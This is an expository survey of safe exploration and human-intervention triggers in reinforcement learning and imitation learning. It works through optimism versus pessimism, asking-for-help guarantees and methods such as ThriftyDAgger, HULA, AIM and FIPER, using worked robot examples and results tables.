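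Punjwani and Goldblum's separate explorer produced the largest gains over a base model, between 8 and 16 points at 64 attempts. Even these gains could come from sharpening. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has only a 6% chance of solving it within 64, so a model that learned to solve it reliably would appear to have gained a new ability.

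## Deciding whether to explore, avoid or ask

An agent will avoid unfamiliar states if it subtracts its exploration bonus instead of adding it. If a supervisor is available, the agent can also ask for help. The right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether the agent could recover from it.

### Adding or subtracting uncertainty

UCB1 and the other bonus methods follow the principle of *optimism under uncertainty*, whereas *pessimism under uncertainty* subtracts the bonus from the estimated value. With the earlier bonus of $0.5/\sqrt{\text{visits}}$, the warehouse robot's aisles score as follows:

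| Aisle | Visits | Estimate | Optimistic score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.675 |
| B | 100 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 16 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| D | 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The optimistic robot takes aisle D and the pessimistic one stays in aisle A. A robot that ignored uncertainty would also stay in A, so pessimism doesn't change the choice here. It would change the choice if the single trip down D had earned 0.95. The robot that ignored uncertainty would then switch to D, while the pessimistic one would score D at 0.45 and stay in A.

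Pessimism is especially useful when an agent has to learn from a fixed dataset, a setting known as *offline reinforcement learning*. Suppose the warehouse's records include one trip along each of twenty side routes. Every side route is really worth 0.50, but single trips vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. On average, the luckiest of the twenty trips earns about 0.87. An agent that trusts the records will prefer that route to aisle A and lose 0.20 on every delivery. If it could still collect data, a few more trips along that route would correct the mistake.

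A common remedy is to train on a reward with a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ is an uncertainty signal, such as ensemble disagreement, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The formula is the same as for an exploration bonus, except that the uncertainty term is subtracted instead of added. A penalty of 0.5 for a route with one recorded trip lowers the lucky route's score to 0.37, well below aisle A's.

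Pessimism can also make mistakes last. A pessimistic agent avoids the states it underrates, so it never learns their true value unless the information comes from somewhere else. An optimistic agent visits the states it overrates and corrects its estimates.

### When mistakes can be undone

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) points out that optimism relies on later gains making up for early mistakes. Standard guarantees include conditions that make this possible. Some bound the reward, which limits the loss from any one action. Others restart the agent after every episode, or require that it can get from any state to any other. These conditions can hold in a simulator, but not for a robot that injures someone, because nothing it does afterwards makes up for the injury. An agent should therefore be optimistic if it can undo its mistakes and pessimistic otherwise.

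The same robot may need to explore at some times and be cautious at others. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) proposes letting an agent train freely in simulators and then adapt cautiously to the real environment. The agent's model keeps learning from data collected during the cautious phase, and its predictions become less uncertain.

Pessimism doesn't solve the whole problem, though. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions that it can't tell apart beforehand. One leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. Whatever rule the agent follows, it will choose wrongly at least half the time in at least one version of the problem. Any useful guarantee must therefore also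 assume that errors are recoverable, that the agent knows something about the dangers in advance, or that it can ask someone.

### What a visit to aisle D is worth

Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that aisle D's true value is 0.90 and the robot's one poor trip was bad luck. With 1,000 deliveries left, switching from A to D would then gain 0.20 per delivery, or 200 in total, so the expected gain from finding out is 20. Four trial visits are enough to find out, and each earns 0.40 less than a trip down A.

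Each visit also has a 0.02 chance of causing damage that reduces the reward by 100 units, as much as 100 perfect deliveries earn. The robot can call a supervisor, who prevents the damage by walking ahead and clearing the aisle. This reduces the reward by 0.5 per visit.

| | Explore alone | Ask | Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from finding a better aisle | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Reward forgone on four visits | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |
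| Expected damage | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of requests | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Net | 10.4 | 16.4 | 0 |

Asking is best. If the chance of damage is 0.05 instead of 0.02, the expected damage rises to 20 and exploring alone nets −1.6, which is worse than avoiding the aisle, while asking still nets 16.4.

Exploring alone beats avoiding only if the chance of damage is below 4.6% per visit. Asking beats exploring alone if that chance is above 0.5%, and beats avoiding if the penalty for a request is below 4.6. Even a supervised trial isn't worthwhile with fewer than 180 deliveries left.

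Irreversible damage changes the result more. If an accident destroyed the robot, it would lose the roughly 700 units of reward it could still have earned in aisle A. Four visits, each with a 2% risk of such an accident, would then lose about 54 units on average, far more than the expected gain.

All of this depends on the chance of damage, which the robot knows least about in the aisle it knows least. If it has never had an accident, its record rules out only damage rates above these limits, at the usual 95% level:

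| Aisle | Accident-free visits | Highest damage rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.7% |
| B | 100 | 3% |
| C | 16 | 17% |
| D | 1 | 95% |

The robot would need 59 accident-free visits to rule out a damage rate above 5%, but it is deciding whether to risk just four visits. It has to estimate the damage rate from another source, such as similar aisles or a supervisor.

### Learning caution from disagreement

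An agent can also become cautious without any estimate of the danger. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained networks to predict the rewards for eleven actions in response to images of handwritten digits. Ten actions each named a digit and earned 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh, asking for help, always earned 0.25. The experimenters then showed the agent pictures of clothing and letters.

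An agent that relied on a single network rarely asked for help, because it chose a digit whenever any of the ten had a predicted reward above 0.25. The more cautious version repeatedly drew 20 networks from a large ensemble, found the one that predicted the lowest reward for its current policy, and improved the policy using that network's predictions.

Suppose ten networks predict a reward of 0.9 for calling a boot a seven, and ten predict 0. The average is 0.45, which is higher than the predicted reward for asking for help. But the lowest prediction is 0, so a policy that chooses the action with the best worst-case prediction asks for help. The networks agree on the reward for asking because it never varied in training, so they learned to ignore the image when predicting it.

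| Images | Single network asks | Worst of 20 networks asks |
|---|---|---|
| New digits | Almost never | 2% |
| Clothing | About 2% | 89% |
| Letters | About 1% | 68% |

Most of the letters on which the cautious agent didn't ask looked like digits, such as "o", "s" and "l". In these tests, it prepared for the worst network on each image separately. When it had to find a single policy for all the clothing images, it asked on only 29% of them. A network that is worst on average across 10,000 images may make a harmless prediction on any given one.

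Another task had no help action. Naming digit $a$ earned $a + 1$ if correct and lost $(a+2)/9$ if wrong, so a wrong "nine" lost 1.22 and a wrong "zero" only 0.22. If the agent guesses blindly, every answer has the same expected reward of −0.1, but "zero" has the smallest possible loss. The method reportedly produced cautious behaviour in this task too, without being told which action was safe.

The method requires a lot of computation, since 100 rounds of improvement used 2,000 networks. It also works only if the networks disagree where they are wrong. If they all mistake an image of a boot for the digit seven, the worst prediction looks as good as the best, so the method won't detect the mistake.

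### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyse an idealised agent that takes the same idea much further. It considers a vast set of *world models*, each a complete account of how the world responds to the agent's actions, and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a number $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

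$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

$V_\nu^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in world model $\nu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of models the agent has selected. Cohen and Hutter adapted this from an earlier optimistic agent that uses a maximum instead of the minimum.

Suppose the robot has three models of the warehouse:

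| World model | Probability | Value of D | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle D is clear | 70% | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Aisle D is slow | 20% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| A shelf in aisle D will collapse | 10% | 0 | 0.70 |

With $\beta = 0.85$, the robot needs to consider only the top two models. Aisle D is worth at least 0.75 in both, so the robot takes it. With $\beta = 0.95$, the robot must also include the third model, in which D is worth nothing, so it stays in A.

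Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can ask a supervisor, whom Cohen and Hutter call a mentor, to choose for it. To decide whether to ask, it draws one world model and one guess about the supervisor's policy at random from its beliefs, and calculates that policy's value in that model. It asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.95, the robot is sure that the supervisor would take aisle D, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. When the robot draws the model in which D is clear, the supervisor's choice looks 0.25 better than its own, so it asks 12.5% of the time. Averaged over all three models, it asks on about 9% of steps. The agent always asks if every option has a worst-case value of zero, as may happen in a completely new situation.

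Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the supervisor's, while the chance of asking goes to zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own initiative is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

Here $w_E$ is the agent's prior probability for a model that matches the real world exactly until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever after. Because of this match, no observation before $E$ can count against the model relative to the true one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays in the selected set, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or asks. This holds for any $E$ simple enough for some model in the set to detect, even if nobody has described $E$ to the agent or thought of it.

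The guarantee has several limitations. If $w_E$ is one in a million, $\beta$ must be at least 0.99999999 for the formula to give a 99% guarantee. No computer can run the agent with a realistic set of models. The results about performance and requests hold only in the limit and don't specify how long the agent takes to approach it. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events, so the agent's caution works against useful discoveries as much as against disasters.

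In a forum post with the paper's title, its first author, michaelcohen (2020), doubts whether the agent would be useful at a level of pessimism high enough to be safe. Rohin Shah comments on the post that the agent might always defer. The agent does more than imitate its supervisor, however. If the supervisor flips a coin to choose between two actions, and one earns twice as much as the other, the agent learns to favour the better one at any level of pessimism. Both actions have precedents, so the agent doesn't have to try anything new.

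### Asking when nothing similar has come up

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do without beliefs about whole worlds and use a measure of distance between situations. Their agent has one aim, to avoid catastrophe, meaning any harm that nobody can repair. If $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

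$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, a_t)$$

for situations $x_t$ and actions $a_t$. A product is much less forgiving than an average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent's *regret* is the supervisor's product minus its own, and the goal is for this total to approach zero. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the supervisor's actions when it asks.

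To learn anything about new situations, it needs an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. If the supervisor would take action $\pi^m(x)$ in situation $x$, then for any other situation $x'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

So copying what the supervisor did in a similar situation adds a risk of at most $L$ times the distance between the two. With $L = 0.01$ and a distance of 0.5, the added risk is at most 0.005. In the aisle D example, that is the risk at which a request costing 0.5 just pays for itself. (Setting such a threshold in practice is harder, because $L$ is usually unknown.)

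This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the request rate goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1, so in some problems the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the supervisor is perfectly safe.

The proof places situations along a line of length 1 and cuts it into short sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe, and it can't be inferred from neighbouring sections. The risk of the other action is highest in the middle of the section and falls gradually to zero at the edges, so the risk never changes abruptly.

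Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 requests, and $L$ is 1. The agent never makes a request in at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. A wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.000025, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of getting through them all is roughly one in 77,000.

This problem is impossible because the supervisor's policy can switch at any point along the line. The agent can succeed if the policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of two actions. For example, the class of rules "enter an aisle if it is wider than some limit" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule enters a narrow aisle and refuses a wider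 one. The proof also requires either that situations don't cluster too tightly or that the class meets a stricter measure of simplicity.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep a weight for each candidate policy. Ask the supervisor at random times, and lower the weights of policies that would have acted differently.
2. At each step, draw a policy according to the weights and see what action it proposes.
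3. Look for the most similar situation on record in which the supervisor took that same action. If it is too far away, ask. Otherwise, take the action.

The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. The check covers the action as well as the situation, unlike an RND score, so a robot that has only seen its supervisor drive forwards through an aisle would ask before reversing there.

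With this algorithm, the total regret and the request rate both go to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. This result compares runs of different lengths, and the agent doesn't become safer during a single run. A longer run uses a smaller distance threshold, so the agent asks about situations that it would have treated as familiar on a shorter run.

### Earning reward when nothing resets

A delivery robot can avoid catastrophe by standing still, but it must make deliveries to be useful. In their 2025 extension, Plaut and colleagues add an ordinary reward. The agent can't restart, and its actions can permanently change which states it can reach. They compare the agent's total reward with what the supervisor would have earned from the same starting point.

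The comparison matters because some earlier guarantees are relative only to what an agent can still achieve from the state it has reached. By that standard, an agent that has entered "Hell" counts as optimal from then on, because no action there earns any reward.

The algorithm is nearly the same as before. If it is safe against every danger that local generalization allows, the agent's states stay close to those the supervisor would have reached, and the agent loses at most $T + 1$ times the total added risk in reward. For example, if the added risk over 1,000 steps is 0.01, the agent loses at most about 10 of a possible 1,000 units of reward. The average loss per step and the request rate both go to zero.

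They shrink very slowly when a situation has many features. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the request rate in the theorem is $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ for $n$ features:

| Features | Request rate over a million steps | Steps needed for a 1% request rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^8$ |
| 3 | 18% | $10^{16}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

These are upper limits, and a real agent might ask for help much less often. But they don't guarantee that a robot with a camera would ever become independent. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting from recorded data could greatly reduce the number of requests.

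The guarantee is also limited by how well the supervisor chooses. Asking helps in the aisle D calculation because the supervisor makes a trial visit safe, but in these theorems the supervisor chooses the action. If the supervisor always takes aisle A, the robot can meet the guarantee without learning that D is better.

### Abstaining without a supervisor

When nobody is available to ask, the agent needs another safe option. Liaw and Plaut's agent can *commit*, which means following a policy it learned earlier, or *abstain*, which means doing nothing or switching to a safe fallback. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining always earns 0 and the agent doesn't learn what committing would have earned.

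Liaw and Plaut measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from a reference situation in which the learned policy works well. They assume that the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. They then prove two negative results:

- Suppose very distant situations are so common that the average distance is infinite. Then there are reward functions for which any agent that always commits on its first step has infinite expected regret. This rules out methods like UCB1 that begin by trying everything once.
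- If every situation is very far away, at a distance that grows with the length of the run, no algorithm can do well. An agent that never commits may miss a reward at every step, and an agent that commits once may lose more than it could ever earn back.

Their algorithm draws a *trusted region* around the reference situation, with a radius of $\ln T$, and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until the cell's average reward plus the uncertainty is negative, which shows that committing there is harmful. The algorithm can be optimistic inside the region, despite being pessimistic outside it, because the limit on how fast rewards change also limits the harm from one mistake.

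If situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the regret per step goes to zero. Regret here is measured against the best possible choice between committing and abstaining, so the agent isn't limited by a supervisor's ability.

Simulations with a single feature and up to 500,000 steps compared the cautious algorithm with UCB1, adapted to the same kind of cells. Distant situations were either rare or common, and the reward for committing was either always 1 or fell steadily with distance. The cautious algorithm did well in all four combinations. UCB1 did well in three, but did terribly when distant situations were common and the reward fell with distance. However, the cautious algorithm's radius for 500,000 steps is only about 13. With the distribution in which distant situations were common, about 5% of situations lie outside that radius, and the agent abstains there even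 if committing would always have been better.

### How well the assumptions hold

The results of Plaut and colleagues and of Liaw and Plaut assume that danger changes gradually with the distance between situations. Whether it does depends on how the agent represents those situations. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a bad measure of similarity, and a better representation would place the two spots far apart. The person at the far end of the aisle is a harder case, because the few pixels they occupy change the safe action from driving on to stopping.

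The agent needs correct distances, but it doesn't need to know the right representation. Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, calls it an open question whether standard novelty detectors in effect compute such distances. There is reason to doubt it, since several of them did no better than asking for help at random in the video game CoinRun. Ensemble disagreement can also become almost unrelated to actual error far from the training data, where these theorems most need a reliable distance.

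Liaw and Plaut's algorithm must know $L$ in advance. If $L$ is set too low, the trusted region contains worse dangers than the agent has allowed for. As with the unknown damage rate in aisle D, someone still has to estimate the danger before the agent has experienced it.

Human supervisors also fall short of what the theory assumes. A person may answer too slowly for a moving robot, so the robot needs something safe to do while it waits. Cohen and Hutter warn against relying on a supervisor to step in unprompted, since a person who would never cause a certain disaster may still fail to recognise the steps leading to it. Abstaining isn't always safe either, because a robot that stops in a fire exit blocks it.

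Plaut reports some evidence that language models can act more cautiously without becoming much less helpful. The experiment tested twelve models on 144 simulated tasks using tools such as web browsers. When the instructions said exactly when to quit, for example if the model couldn't rule out harm, the average safety score rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Merely mentioning the option to quit raised safety by 0.17. Another language model did the scoring. The experiment didn't test instructions that stressed safety without mentioning quitting, so the gain may come partly from the reminder to be careful.

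## Setting the trigger for human intervention

A robot that can ask for help needs a trigger for asking and a rule for when it gets control back. Most research on both comes from *interactive imitation learning*, in which a robot learns to copy a supervisor who can take over while it practises. The takeovers counter distribution shift, which occurs when small errors lead the robot into situations where it has no examples to copy because the original demonstrations didn't cover them.

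### Who notices the problem

In HG-DAgger, a 2019 method, a person watches the robot and takes control whenever something looks wrong. The person may spot a danger that no signal detects, but can't do other work while watching. If the robot requests help instead, the person can do other work between requests. However, the requests interrupt that work, and nobody steps in when the signal is mistakenly low.

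Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, write the supervisor's burden as

$$B = C \times (L + I)$$

Here $C$ is the number of takeovers, $I$ is the average number of actions in each, and $L$ is the time lost in switching to the robot and back, measured in steps. If each takeover loses 20 steps to switching, ten takeovers of 15 actions take 350 steps in total. Five takeovers of 30 actions take 250 steps and give the robot just as many actions to learn from. Fewer, longer takeovers therefore take less time for the same number of actions.

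The formula leaves out the time the human spends watching, which is the main burden when the human decides when to step in. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, compared human-started and program-started help with a human expert in a car-racing game. The trained agent did about as well either way, from a similar number of demonstrations. But when the program asked for help, the game could run at high speed until a request came, so the expert spent much less time at the screen.

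### Novelty and risk in ThriftyDAgger

ThriftyDAgger combines two signals to decide when a robot should request human intervention. Its novelty signal is the variance among the actions proposed by an ensemble of five policy networks, averaged over the components of the action (such as movement along each axis). Each network is trained on a different resample of the supervisor's actions.

A trigger based only on novelty misses familiar situations in which a small error causes failure. Suppose the warehouse robot has to pass through a narrow gate, and its supervisor has demonstrated this hundreds of times. The five networks output nearly the same action, so novelty is low, but an error of a centimetre, harmless on the open floor, jams the robot against the post. Hoque and colleagues give bringing a spoon to someone's mouth and placing an object on a crowded shelf as examples of tasks that need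 this precision.

Their other signal therefore estimates the risk of failure. A network $Q(s,a)$ learns the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its own policy:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = 1 - Q(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a goal state} \\ \gamma\, Q(s', a') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the robot would take there. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9999, so success a hundred steps away still counts for 0.99. If the robot gets through the gate on 60 attempts out of 100, the risk just before the gate is about 0.4, and the update passes this risk back to the states that lead there. The network needs to see the robot's own failures to learn this, so the robot regularly attempts the task alone.

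The robot asks for help if either the novelty signal or the risk estimate exceeds its threshold. The risk estimate is only reliable near situations in the training data, so the novelty signal has to trigger requests for help in unfamiliar ones.

### Turning a budget into a threshold

Neither the novelty score nor the risk score has a natural unit, so a designer can't easily say what value is too high. In ThriftyDAgger, the designer instead chooses a budget $\alpha$, the share of steps on which the robot may request help, and the algorithm sets each threshold at the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the scores in states the robot has visited. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and 2,000 recorded states, the 20 highest novelty scores and the 20 highest risk scores lie above their respective thresholds.

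Each signal's threshold is set to flag 1% of states, so the two together can flag more. The total is 1% if both signals flag the same states, 2% if they never overlap, and 1.99% if they are independent. In a simulated task, Hoque and colleagues measured rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, for a total of at most 1.94%. A designer who wants a total of no more than 1% could set each signal to flag 0.5%.

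The budget describes the states already on record, and the rate changes when the environment does. Suppose novelty scores follow a normal distribution, so that the 1% threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above the average. If the warehouse refits its aisles and every score rises, the threshold stays where it was:

| Rise in average novelty (standard deviations) | Steps above the threshold |
|---|---|
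| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 37% |

The refit affects every robot in the building at once, so their requests arrive together and queue for the same few people.

ThriftyDAgger recomputes its thresholds after every episode, which brings the rate of help requests down again even if the robot hasn't improved. In the last row of the table, if the robot learns nothing, the 1% threshold rises to about 4.05 standard deviations above the old average once half of the recorded states come from the new layout. Only 2% of steps in the new layout exceed that threshold, so the robot almost stops asking for help with a layout it still can't handle. A quantile controls how often the robot asks but not how much danger it accepts, so it also keeps flagging the top 1% of states after the robot has mastered everything.

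*Safe end-to-end imitation learning for model predictive control* (Lee, Saigol and Theodorou, 2018) used reinforcement learning to find the uncertainty threshold at which a simulated car should return control to an expert controller. The designer then has to choose a reward instead of the threshold.

### Handing control back

A robot that takes back control as soon as its risk score falls below the threshold for requesting help may request help again a moment later. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and the scores over five steps are 0.62, 0.58, 0.61, 0.57 and 0.63. The supervisor takes over three times. If the robot has to wait until the score falls below 0.20 before taking back control, the supervisor takes over once.

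ThriftyDAgger returns control to the robot only when risk falls below the median for the states the robot has visited, far below the 99th percentile that triggers a request for help. The supervisor's action must also differ from the one the robot would have taken by less than the average gap left after training. This comparison needs no extra input from the supervisor, who is already acting. However, it can prolong a takeover needlessly, since two different actions may be equally good on an open floor.

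Biré and colleagues use a simpler rule. Their trigger is an RND score, which Burda and colleagues designed as an exploration bonus. The expert keeps control until the score has stayed below the threshold for a set number of consecutive steps.

### What ThriftyDAgger gained

In Hoque and colleagues' main test, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. Every method started from 30 human demonstrations, and the robot that received no takeovers was given extra ones. The interactive methods then trained for 10,000 steps. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, two earlier algorithms, trigger a takeover when they predict a large gap between the robot's action and the supervisor's. The last column shows how many of 100 attempts the trained robot completed without help.

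| Method | Takeovers in training | Human actions in takeovers | Successes alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | – | – | 24 |
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger (human watches) | 124 | 1,705 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 87 | 936 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 60 | 2,555 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger, both | 84 | 4,153 | 73 |

Removing either signal lowered the result from 73 to 49, so both contributed. ThriftyDAgger also outperformed HG-DAgger, in which the human decides when to intervene, but the supervisor gave ThriftyDAgger 2.4 times as many actions, so some of its lead may come from having more data to copy. More data doesn't always produce better results, though, since SafeDAgger received more actions than LazyDAgger and did half as well.

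The table also shows that a request budget does little to limit the supervisor's work. ThriftyDAgger started only 84 takeovers, but its strict hand-back rule made them last 49 steps on average, so the human was in control for 42% of the run. By the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger burdens the supervisor less than HG-DAgger only if each switch counts as more than about 61 steps. If watching time is included, ThriftyDAgger has the lower burden, because HG-DAgger's supervisor has to pay attention for all 10,000 steps.

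Results on two other tasks were closer. In simulated block stacking, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 52 times in 100 and HG-DAgger 56 times, and ThriftyDAgger again used more human actions. Using risk alone gave 8 successes, and using novelty alone gave 31. On a real surgical robot that had to route a cable around four pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human effort (347 and 301 actions). ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials and HG-DAgger in 10, but 15 trials are too few to show which is better. When a supervisor remained on call after training, both methods completed every trial of the peg and cable tasks.

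### One person, three robots

Letting robots request help should be most useful when one person supervises several of them. Hoque and colleagues tested this with ten people, who each supervised three simulated robots on the peg task. Between requests, the participants played a card-matching memory game. Requests waited in a queue, and a chime alerted the participant to them. Participants did not play the game when using HG-DAgger, because they had to watch all three robots. Each person tried every method, in random order. The figures are averages per person over 350 time steps.

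| | HG-DAgger | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks completed | 5.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 9.2 |
| Takeovers | 10.6 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Human actions | 198 | 234 | 220 | 179 |
| Seconds spent steering | 533 | 448 | 415 | 365 |
| Card pairs found | – | 17.7 | 20.9 | 33.0 |
| Robot idle time (steps) | – | 38.4 | 37.1 | 25.8 |

ThriftyDAgger performed best on every measure. Unlike in training, it also required fewer human actions here than the alternatives. Participants found it hard to keep track of three robots at once, which may explain why full-time watching did no better than LazyDAgger. They reported the most frustration with HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger.

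SafeDAgger performed poorly partly because of its threshold. Hoque and colleagues used the recommended value, which marked about 20% of states as unsafe, while ThriftyDAgger had a budget of 1% per signal. The study therefore compares complete systems, including their thresholds, and doesn't show how much better the underlying signals are.

### Signals that respond to different troubles

Other triggers use the agent's estimates of reward. RCMP, a 2020 method by Da Silva and colleagues, keeps several value estimates and asks for advice when they disagree. Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, use the variance of the *return* instead, meaning the total discounted reward from the present state onward. Their method, HULA, learns the average return $Q$ as usual, along with the average squared return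 $M$. The return is the present reward $r$ plus $\gamma$ times the return from the next state, and squaring that sum gives the update for $M$:

$$M(s,a) \leftarrow r^2 + 2\gamma r\,Q(s',a') + \gamma^2 M(s',a'), \qquad \text{variance} = M(s,a) - Q(s,a)^2$$

RCMP's signal measures epistemic uncertainty, and HULA's measures aleatoric uncertainty. After 10,000 pulls of the slot machine, RCMP's signal would be close to zero, but the variance of the return from one pull would still be 0.25.

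The next table applies four signals to the warehouse robot, assuming that a successful delivery earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and the supervisor has demonstrated both gates many times.

| Situation | Policy disagreement | Risk | Value disagreement | Return variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle it always gets through | Low | 0 | Low | 0 |
| Practised gate, fails half the time | Low | 0.5 | Low | 0.25 |
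| Practised gate, always fails | Low | 1 | Low | 0 |
| Aisle it has never seen | High | Unreliable | High | Unreliable |

HULA would request help at the gate where the robot fails half the time, but not at the gate where it always fails, because that outcome is certain. ThriftyDAgger's combination of signals would request help in every row where it is needed.

HULA's advantage is that it needs no expert during training. Singi and colleagues tested it on small grid worlds against an agent that learned when to ask for help by paying a penalty for each request. That agent needed about 70,000 expert calls in training. On a map with traps, the two did about equally well with the same number of calls after training. On a map where the agent could not always tell where it was, HULA did better when calls were scarce. On a map with a risky shortcut, HULA did worse. The other agent had learned to head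 for the shortcut and call for help there, but the HULA agent had trained without help, so it could not plan to use it and learned to go around the shortcut.

Two of these maps also suit return variance unusually well, because the agent moved as intended only 45% of the time and otherwise in a random direction, while the expert's actions always worked. A supervisor who can't remove the randomness wouldn't help in those states.

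### Learning the trigger from corrections

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) argue that uncertainty is the wrong thing to measure. In their simulated driving example, a car ahead suddenly turned right and an expert would have intervened, but the ensemble's variance stayed low. Later, the variance triggered a request for intervention on a curve that the agent could already handle.

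AIM trains a network to predict which actions a supervisor would correct. The network gives each state-action pair a score. Training pushes the score towards −1 for the supervisor's own action, and towards +1 for the agent's action in the same state if the two actions differ by more than a set amount. Another training term passes high scores back to earlier states, so the agent can ask for help before it makes the mistake. Because the training labels depend on the current policy, the score in a state falls once the agent acts as the supervisor would.

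Each method had a budget of 2,000 steps of expert attention, after which the agents drove alone on new roads:

| Method | Successful drives |
|---|---|
| AIM | 82% |
| AIM without the term that passes scores back | 57% |
| HG-DAgger | 61% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 58% |
| The expert itself | 84% |

The budget is fair to both arrangements because it includes every step that HG-DAgger's expert watches. But the "expert" was a trained network, and AIM's labels assume that a supervisor objects whenever the agent's action differs from the supervisor's own. If a human supervisor passed a parked forklift on the left one day and on the right the next, these labels would mark good actions as mistakes.

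### Alarms for a whole run

A budget per step says little about how often a whole delivery goes uninterrupted. At a rate of 1%, a run of 175 steps has an 83% chance of at least one request if the steps are independent. (Scores at neighbouring steps usually rise and fall together, so the real figure is lower.)

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, limit false alarms per run instead, using *conformal prediction*. In its simplest form, the designer records some successful runs, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold so that only a share $\delta$ of these maxima exceed it. With 50 runs and $\delta = 0.1$, about five maxima exceed the threshold. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 10% chance of setting off the alarm at any point during the run. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures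 the alarm catches, because only successful runs are used to set the threshold.

Their system, FIPER, combines an RND score on the policy's internal features with the entropy of the actions the policy might take. They prefer entropy to variance because there may be several good ways to do a task. Suppose half the sampled actions pass 10 cm to the left of an obstacle and half pass 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², but the entropy is only one bit if positions are sorted into 1 cm bins. If the actions are instead spread evenly over the 20 cm between those points, the entropy rises to 4.3 bits but the variance falls to 33 cm², so the policy with two clear plans would seem more uncertain if uncertainty were measured by variance.

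ThriftyDAgger asks when either signal is high, whereas FIPER requires both. Römer and colleagues tried each rule on three simulated and two real robot tasks, with two ways of setting the threshold:

| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals | Constant | 59% | 13% | 45% of the time limit |
| Either signal | Constant | 93% | 57% | 20% |
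| Both signals | Separate for each time step | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either signal | Separate for each time step | 100% | 95% | 2% |

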